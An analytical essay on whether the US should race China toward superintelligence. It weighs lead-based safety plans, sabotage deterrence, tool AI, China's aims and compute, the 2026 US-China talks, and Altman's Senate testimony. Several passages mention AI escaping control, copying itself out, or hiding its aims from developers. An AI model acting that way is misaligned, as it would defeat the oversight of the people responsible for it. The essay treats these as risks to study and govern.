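Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks fear of losing control is a reason to be ahead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a "healthy lead" would give the democracies a margin for error in the dangerous period when superintelligence arrives. They could use up part of that lead to get safety right, for example by doing extra work to prevent misalignment while AI systems were rapidly improving AI.

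He also proposes that the US offer China a deal once it is clear that the US will win. China would get a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return would accept rules on safety and on who may build such systems. Like Amodei's entente strategy, this plan seeks an agreement through winning the race, whereas Katzke and Futerman want an agreement instead of a race.

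The plan is coherent, and it has an advantage over a treaty because nobody has to trust China before the US is safely ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' result about leads and safety also supports it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan for the US to pull ahead and use its lead for safety would work. They argue that the US could lose the race, that the race could lead to war, and that nobody might control the resulting AI. In their view, Aschenbrenner assumes that China would wait while the US pulled ahead, and that the US could then intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would want to use the lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would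 be aligned.

The timing is also a problem. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a few months could be decisive during a rapid "intelligence explosion", when AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Those months would be extremely useful for both safety research and winning. To use them for safety research, the government would have to give up its lead just when its generals were most eager to use it.

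A lead might also be used against people at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies could use it to stage a coup. The value model counts a safe democratic lead as 1, which assumes that the winner stays democratic. If the risk of a coup lowers the value of a democratic victory to 0.8, slowing down scores slightly higher than rushing in the original example, 0.567 to 0.561.

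Rendall and colleagues make a good case against an all-out race, but some of their evidence also helps those who support one. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also warn that the least cautious developer may determine what happens to everyone. A careful developer could reply that it needs to stay ahead for this reason. That reply works only if the developer is more careful than its rivals and stays so under pressure.

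### Deterring superintelligence with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to compete with China without trying to reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks organised the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt led the national security commission that warned about Chinese AI, and Wang had told Trump two months earlier that America must win "the AI War". They argue that a state that bids for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of a superintelligence, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, they may all die. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project without first settling which outcome is more likely.

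They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each state knows that if it tries to build superintelligence alone, other states will disable the project. Those states could begin with spying and go on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that a model performs poorly. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. The three think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

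Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists but governments need to maintain it. They recommend telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which response, building data centres away from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. The US and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections could later replace some of the spying, perhaps done by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

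Under the scheme, states would still compete over AI-equipped weapons, domestic chip factories and economic growth, which Hendrycks and colleagues think countries can survive. But states would not compete to hand AI research over entirely to AI. The researchers think countries could not survive that competition, and they consider handing over AI research the most likely route to a sudden loss of control. If people ran that process at full speed with today's safeguards, they write, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

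Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how rivalry makes officials reckless. During the Cold War, some people said "Better dead than Red", and officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of losing control near that figure. By this standard, both rushing and slowing down are unacceptable in the worked example, since even the slower policy carries a 10% chance of catastrophe.

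Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be strong enough to deter a rival. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the US or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then it might be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert sabotage partly because developers may mistake it for an ordinary fault, but sabotage that developers don't recognize cannot deter them.

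Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence to slow progress but not halt it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain as a deterrent, which would be dangerously unstable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still count deterrence among the promising options because it slows both sides, while a race speeds both up.

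Deterrence also fits poorly with a plan to win. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped for "robust military superiority" and perhaps a permanent advantage, and Katzke and Futerman cite that passage as a reason for China to fear an American project. Under the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, such a bid invites sabotage. Someone who accepts their scheme can still want to stay competitive with China, but cannot consistently pursue a decisive strategic advantage.

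### Tegmark's case against building AGI

Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone can control it. An arms race would at least leave the winner better off than the loser. In the value model, his view puts both c and c′ close to 1, so every policy has a value close to zero and it hardly matters who is ahead.

Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. A company might say it has a plan but is keeping it from competitors. Tegmark answers that this makes no sense, because a company that loses the race would still much rather have the winner control its AI than see uncontrolled machines take over. The argument is persuasive for methods that only make AI safer, but less so for methods that also make AI more useful, because a company would lose an advantage by sharing them.

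Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals, such as discovering medicines. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and nobody could deploy AGI until its makers had shown with numbers that it was safe. Tegmark notes that regulators already require a numerical estimate of meltdown risk before they approve a nuclear reactor. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would also cover development. The US and China could adopt such rules separately, and would then share an interest in making other countries follow them.

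This plan requires less trust than a treaty, at least at first. It also addresses the fear of falling behind, since a country could use tool AI for its economy and army. But it relies on regulators being able to tell a controllable tool from something more dangerous, even though a tool that writes excellent software can also help people build AGI. It also relies on China applying a similar rule before an American ban sets the US back.

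Amodei's best answer to Tegmark is that the chance of losing control may be far below 100%. He treats it as a real risk that researchers can measure and reduce, and if the chance is 10%, it matters a great deal who wins the race. Neither man can prove his estimate. Tegmark's demand for a published plan is still fair, because people who propose to take a risk on everyone's behalf ought to explain why they think it is small.

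### Restricting China's chips while asking for its cooperation

The Internet Governance Project makes its strongest charge of incoherence against Anthropic's position on China, writing that it is "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance". In July 2026, Anthropic backed the employees' letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Such an effort would need China to take part, but Anthropic also wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of illicitly copying American models.

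Rivals have cooperated on safety while competing before. Rendall and colleagues recount that during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries were still competing in nuclear arms, but an accidental launch by either side would have hurt both. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries should share ways of preventing misalignment for the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that the US could encourage China to keep its AI chips away from terrorists, since neither country would gain from losing track of the chips.

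A country can restrict a rival's access to chips and also ask it to accept a common limit without contradicting itself. The restrictions might even help if they give China a reason to bargain. But the two policies also interfere with each other. A treaty needs trust, and a country whose rival openly tries to hold it back will suspect that a proposed pause has the same purpose. China would be less suspicious if the US offered to slow its own developers under the same rules, or to relax some chip restrictions once inspectors could verify a limit. Without either offer, China has little reason to agree.

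### Whether the leader will spend the lead

A lead protects against misalignment only if the country or company that holds it gives some of it up by slowing down. In the value model, even a certain victory is worth only 0.75 if the chance of catastrophe stays at 25%. Slowing down under the protection of chip controls is worth 0.831, although it leaves a 10% chance that China will be first.

That suggests that anyone who says America must stay ahead to be safe should also say when they would slow down. A useful answer would specify what evidence would trigger a slowdown, how much of the lead they would give up, and who could make every American developer comply. For example, a government might promise to halt the training of more capable models for up to six months if tests showed that a leading model was hiding its aims from its developers.

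Without such a commitment, a company can always put off slowing down. It may see the danger as distant while the lead is large, and stopping as too risky when the lead is small. It will also find an ambiguous warning sign less alarming if it expects a rival to overtake it.

If America announced the conditions under which it would pause, a rival could prepare to speed up when the pause began, and a rigid promise might force a pause at a bad moment. Tying the promise to evidence about a model's behaviour would help, because a rival could not predict the date. Officials could also keep chip controls in place during the pause. If they kept all their conditions secret, nobody outside could tell whether they had a plan to slow down.

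By this test, Amodei's 2025 suggestion that the US might use six months of a two-year lead for safety work was a serious start because it gave an amount, but it didn't say what would trigger the delay. Anthropic's *2028* paper gave neither an amount nor a trigger. Aschenbrenner said when the lead should be used, during a period of very rapid progress, but only "if necessary", which leaves the decision to whoever is ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to hold the leader back, so their scheme doesn't rely on the leader's good intentions.

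Someone can consistently want to beat China and fear losing control of AI. They act on both fears if they ask for chip controls and also for a law that would stop American companies at a stated danger point. But if they mention loss of control and ask only for chips, power plants and fewer rules, they are acting only on the fear of losing to China, even if their other fear is sincere.

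## Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

The argument for racing assumes that a rival is about to catch up. If none is, an American developer could pause for six months of safety work without losing ground to a dictatorship. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI, so this argument depends mostly on what China is doing.

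Some versions of the race argument depend more than others on whether China is racing towards superintelligence. David Sacks's market-share argument requires only that China sell AI abroad. The dominance doctrine assumes much more about China. Amadori and colleagues explain that its supporters think even a small lead becomes impossible to close once AI does most AI research. Someone who believes this will worry about a determined rival that is only a few months behind.

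"China is racing" can mean that the government has made superintelligence a goal, that Chinese companies have, or that either has the compute to build it soon. A company may want superintelligence but lack the chips, and a government with plenty of money may want something else.

### What Beijing says it wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of frontier AI, denies that the Chinese government is racing. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He still finds it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

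He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave their reasons in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. The leaders want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports.

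The government's plans fit this description. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does say China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is cautious wording for a state that often sets targets. The Chinese term is also less loaded than "AGI", since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals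 five years from now.

A government that wanted superintelligence might keep quiet about it, so how the Chinese government uses its chips is better evidence than its published plans. A crash programme would need an enormous amount of compute in one place, and Transformer found no concerted move to centralise compute. Rendall and colleagues also do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants America to race, wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes", which implies that it had not done so. The clearest official call for a crash programme came from Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, the kind of project that Altman had reportedly attributed to China in 2017.

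These sources are less independent than they look. Transformer based its article on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored, and Rendall and colleagues also rely partly on him. Much of the evidence dates from 2025 or early 2026, and Beijing's attitude may have changed since. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took this as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technology priority into a central part of its geopolitical strategy. A government can do that without seeking superintelligence, but such a shift would make it harder to argue that China's aims are purely economic.

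### What Chinese companies want and what they spend

China's AI companies are more ambitious than its government. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to pursue AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective, and they list Alibaba, along with Meta, among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. These statements count against the claim that only Americans are trying to build AGI.

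One possible explanation is that "AGI" means something different in China. In Silicon Valley, most people expect to reach it by training language models with ever more compute. Opinion in China is more varied. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. But neither scientist heads any of the three companies, and we cannot infer from their doubts what DeepSeek is trying to build.

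Spending is a better reason to doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, says Chinese developers are instead "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". The gap in spending is real, but Zhipu's and OpenAI's fundraising is a poor measure of its size. Zhipu is a start-up that depends on investors, whereas Alibaba can pay for AI out of the profits of a very large business, and Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors.

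Chinese companies may spend less partly because of constraints on the industry. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital, whereas China has strong industry and plenty of data from particular sectors. Chan also attributes the different direction partly to constraints. If so, Chinese restraint is partly a result of the export controls and could end if the chips became available, so critics of the race story can't treat it simply as evidence of what China would choose.

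### Compute and the size of the gap

Anthropic's *2028* paper, which argues for tighter export controls, gives the starkest figures on compute. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which projects that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Huawei could make more chips and still fall further behind, because Nvidia's output is growing at least twice as fast.

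The analysis adds up the processing power of all the chips each company makes, which accounts for both quality and quantity. Chris McGuire defends this kind of measure in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. A developer can make up for weaker chips, up to a point, by connecting more of them, so comparing only the best Chinese chip with the best American one would be misleading.

Huawei's output is only part of China's compute, because Chinese developers also use chips that they imported legally, smuggled in or rented in foreign data centres. America's compute likewise includes chips made by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Another study that Anthropic cites compares the two countries as a whole, and estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. China would then have about 9% of the American total, which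 is a severe handicap but much less extreme than the comparison of Huawei with Nvidia suggests.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these ratios. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead at no less than several months, but called the estimate "necessarily uncertain". It attributes the small gap to talented Chinese researchers, loopholes in the export controls and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it picks up the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to act against them, so it gains from presenting them as dangerously close and dependent on American technology. But it reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories also name scarce compute as a main obstacle, which supports its account of the chip shortage.

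The gap is even smaller for models that anyone can download. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had set the global standard for open models, and that OpenAI had changed its policy in response. They expected Beijing to keep supporting open release because it wins goodwill abroad. In May 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models to themselves. But Beijing was still supporting open release in September, when *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described it as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

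The Chinese government has not tried to get all the compute it can. By November 2026 the United States was licensing sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent is right about the reason, China is accepting slower progress now in return for independence later. That is a reasonable choice for a government that expects a long contest, but one that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the winner would take everything, would presumably buy every chip it could get.

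### How China could stay close without racing

A country can get close to superintelligence without seeking it. The AI+ Initiative needs models that can write software, read documents and run machines, and developers improve those abilities in much the same way whether their goal is factory automation or AGI. A Chinese company that only wants to sell a good coding assistant will still try to keep up with the best American models, because customers compare its product with American ones. So Ó hÉigeartaigh can be right about Beijing's aims while Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories are not far behind.

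The United States also has reasons to worry about Chinese AI that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Anthropic says that the People's Liberation Army is buying commercial Chinese AI and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic also raises the possibility that a Chinese laboratory could have been the first to build a model like its own Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. The Chinese government would then have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. In that case, a lead of a few months would matter a great deal, even if AI never came close to superintelligence. This is an argument for staying ahead in particular military and hacking abilities, but it does not show that either country should hurry towards a system that nobody may be able to control.

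Chinese companies may also be close behind without being about to overtake. A laboratory that keeps up through distillation needs a better model to copy. If American companies paused, it could catch up with their last released model, but after that it would have to make its own discoveries with perhaps a tenth of the compute. The United States would therefore lose much of its lead in a short pause, but China would not necessarily move in front. A long pause would be riskier, and Anthropic thinks Chinese companies could overtake American ones if Washington leaves the loopholes open.

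The strongest reason for caution about the race story is that it could become true. Rendall and colleagues write that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry among contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School. They think the arms-race image is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself come true.

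There is some evidence of how this could happen. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan while the 2025 World AI Conference was meeting in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a fellow at New America, was there and told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a machine gun. These remarks show that people in China watch American AI for signs of what America intends, as Katzke and Futerman's argument about a threatened rival assumes, but one conversation and one comment are not evidence of a change in national policy.

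American precautions against China, like American boasts, may encourage it to race towards superintelligence. David Sacks and others worry that chip controls push China to build its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that those programmes have produced little that could challenge American leadership. This is a good answer on chips, but it doesn't settle whether Chinese leaders will come to want superintelligence because American officials keep telling them how valuable it is.

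### Chinese concern about losing control

Chinese scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, although American opponents of regulation often suggest that China has no interest in the dangers of AI. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed "red lines" that AI development should not cross. They wrote in their statement, which Amadori and colleagues quote, that humanity "again needs to coordinate to avert a catastrophe" from an unprecedented technology.

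The government has taken up part of this concern. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list several steps:

- In 2024, a resolution that Xi helped to draft proposed an oversight system for AI security.
- In February 2025, leading Chinese AI scientists and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, with government support, as a counterpart to the safety institutes of other countries.
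- In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for the global governance of AI that asks for "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness".

China had also been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, but it still had none when the two wrote.

Xi himself has used language close to talk of losing control of AI. On his visit to Washington in September 2026, he called for AI to stay "always under human control" and said the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, according to the Chinese summary of the talks reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). Taken literally, the call for human control covers misaligned AI, while misuse and abuse refer to what people do with AI.

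It is hard to tell how sincere Xi is. The Communist Party censors chatbots, so it has its own reasons for wanting AI to be controllable, and China trails the US, so it would gain time if the US slowed down. Chinese developers' practices are also less reassuring than officials' statements. Anthropic grants that more and more researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles worry about safety, but says their practices still lag behind American ones. The evidence refutes the claim that nobody in China cares about extreme risks, but it doesn't show that Beijing would give up much to reduce them.

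### The official talks up to November 2026

The US and China agreed to hold new talks about AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told him that the talks would also give Washington a view of China's progress and weaknesses. The first dialogue took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

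On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). By the end of Xi's visit five days later, the two sides had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump nevertheless said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He was thus using the race argument against new limits while agreeing to talk to China about risks.

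CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". When officials now speak of a dialogue on superintelligence, they mean AI in general, so the phrase is not evidence that either government is trying to build something far more capable than people.

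Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again asked for human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they still agreed on "minimum guardrails". Bessent explained the next day that humans should always be involved in military decisions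 that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He said this had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls again, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The military rule addresses one way of losing control of AI, in which governments hand decisions to machines because they fear being slower than the enemy. The alert channel could help contain an AI system that had already escaped its operators, if someone answered the alert. Neither measure limits how capable a model either country may train, so a race to superintelligence could go ahead with both in force. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.

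## Whether talk of China pushed out talk of misaligned AI

In September 2026 Trump cited American leadership as his reason for resisting new guardrails on AI. Critics of the race argument think AI executives had similarly replaced talk of AI that people cannot control with talk of China since 2024. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

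### What displacement would require

Even if executives talked more about China and less about misalignment after 2023, that alone wouldn't show that one subject displaced the other. The two changes could have a common cause or be unrelated.

Talk of China pushed out talk of misaligned AI only if the same people changed what they said. If a new administration brings in officials who never feared misalignment, the public debate changes even though nobody has dropped a warning. The audience must also have been the same, because an executive may tell a defence committee one thing and a research conference another. The speakers must have discussed misalignment before and then discussed China in its place. Finally, the race argument must have been the reason for the change, as it would be if a speechwriter cut a passage about loss of control because it might persuade senators to slow American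 companies down. Reasons are the hardest part to check, since companies rarely publish their drafts.

### Securitization and the risks of race rhetoric

Werner describes Altman's 2024 op-ed as securitization, a term that comes from the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, they argued that an issue becomes a security issue through speech. Someone with authority says that there is a threat to the survival of something people value (the "referent object"). If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Without that acceptance, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". Werner likewise writes that the move succeeds only if the relevant audience sees it as legitimate.

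By this definition, the 2023 warning about extinction was also a securitizing move. It described AI as a threat to humanity, whereas the race argument describes China as a threat to the United States, or to democracy. So AI executives were already presenting AI as a matter of survival before 2024, and the race argument offered Washington a different threat.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also argue that speakers can establish a threat more easily when they can point to things people already consider dangerous, such as tanks. This might make the threat from China easier for Washington to accept, since China has an army, whereas a misaligned superintelligence does not yet exist. Congress also has committees and budgets for dealing with hostile states. This only explains why one warning might succeed better than the other. A government can fear two threats at once, so securitizing China need not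 stop anyone from worrying about AI.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, warned about talk of an AI race in a 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks*. They thought such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, because fear and rivalry make it harder to discuss carefully how AI could benefit everyone, and because it might start a race. An actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make armed conflict more likely. If somebody won, a small group might end up with most of the power. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead.

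Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about the quality of public discussion in general. Race talk could damage that discussion by turning a hearing on privacy into one on power plants, even if nobody had planned to mention misalignment. Ó hÉigeartaigh has continued to criticise race talk. Transformer's article draws on his later research, so it is not independent support for the 2018 paper.

### Four ways China could crowd out misalignment

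A speaker can keep the same alarming language but change the threat from a machine to a rival country. In June 2023 Altman told a conference in Beijing that the stakes for global cooperation had never been higher. In his written statement for a Senate hearing in May 2025, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he wrote that "the stakes could not be higher" and that the United States must lead. After that hearing its chairman, Ted Cruz, said that losing the race to China would be "catastrophic", a word that people who fear losing control of AI also use for what they fear (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

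Werner had noticed the change by August 2024. She wrote that the companies' recent warnings were about an adversary getting powerful AI first, no longer about the dangers of the AI itself. That is a fair description of the op-ed. But Altman made his remarks about the stakes to a Chinese conference and an American committee, and a speaker would probably choose different themes for those two audiences in any year.

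A senator may have seven minutes for questions, and an op-ed runs to about 800 words, so adding China means shortening something else. That could just as well be copyright, jobs or privacy as misaligned AI. The limits also matter less for executives who publish long essays on their own websites, where they can discuss both China and misaligned AI at length.

**Safety rules become a handicap.** Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who accept it think each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk. He cites JD Vance, the US vice president, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In the same speech, Vance said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces.

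The race argument could weaken safety policy without making anyone talk less about misalignment. An official might describe loss of control in detail and still conclude that rules must wait until America has won. Politicians can also use the race to argue the other way. Senator Richard Blumenthal said in 2023 that sensible safeguards were how the country could lead the world. In 2025 Senator Brian Schatz said Americans needed to understand what they were racing for, which he thought included their values.

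**Cooperation with China looks disloyal.** In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI rules. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said politicians like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. People who think controlling AI requires an agreement with China can expect similar attacks.

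The attacks didn't stop Sanders, and within about a week the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI. A president risks less politically by talking to Beijing than a left-wing senator does. Executives who need government contracts might be more easily frightened, but there is no direct evidence that any of them have kept quiet out of fear.

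Transformer may have an interest in the crowding-out argument, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on global catastrophic risks. But Transformer also discloses that the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, funded two research institutes that helped shape Biden's chip restrictions on China. The foundation's money has therefore supported both the race argument and its critics.

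### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May 2023 and 8 May 2025. The hearings are useful to compare because the speaker is the same and the official transcripts include the senators' questions as well as his answers. The first transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the hearing | To begin writing rules for AI | To examine removing regulatory barriers and securing US dominance |
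| Other witnesses | An IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry | Executives of AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft |
| Altman on licensing | Wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences | Called a heavy-handed system of prior approval "disastrous" |
| Altman on loss of control | Proposed testing whether models can copy themselves and escape | Referred to "new risk areas" in his written statement |
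| Altman on rivalry | US leadership is "critical" | American-led AI must prevail over authoritarian AI |
| Altman on AGI | May take a long time, or may not be very far off | Will arrive during Trump's term |

Loss of control took up little of the 2023 hearing. Blumenthal, who chaired it, read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman discussed jobs in his reply and called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature". Marcus, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that Altman had not told the senators what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many ways.

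Altman was most specific when answering Senator John Kennedy, who asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would make. Altman asked for licences for the most capable systems, independent audits, and safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape "into the wild". But when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under the licensing rules, Altman named manipulating people and helping to create new biological agents. Helping to create biological agents is a danger of misuse, and manipulating people could be too.

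Towards the end Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks, which he thought was appropriate, but he also wanted to discuss the dangers of more capable systems. Senator Josh Hawley's closing list of harms covered jobs, privacy, manipulation and elections.

Rivalry with China was already part of the discussion in 2023. Altman said in his opening statement that powerful AI must be developed with democratic values in mind, and that this made American leadership critical. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman first named the risk of slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", though he still wanted the agency. He opposed a six-month pause in AI development because he preferred safety standards to a fixed wait. The argument that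 adversaries were moving ahead and the world would not wait came from Blumenthal.

Senator Dick Durbin told the 2023 witnesses that he couldn't recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them. Two years later, Cruz said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such rules. He had called the hearing to examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). In his opening statement, he presented China as the rival to beat and Europe as the example of what regulation does to an economy.

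Cruz then asked the witnesses how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be to winning the race. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He said that if rules restricted American companies' data, computing power or products, people would use better products from somewhere else. This is the argument that safety rules are a handicap, and Cruz had assumed its premise in his question.

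Altman supported some regulation in 2025. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but he added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned how the world works. He supported rules based on risk and said that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. Of the four witnesses, only Altman thought the country did not need the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards, though he said it could be helpful.

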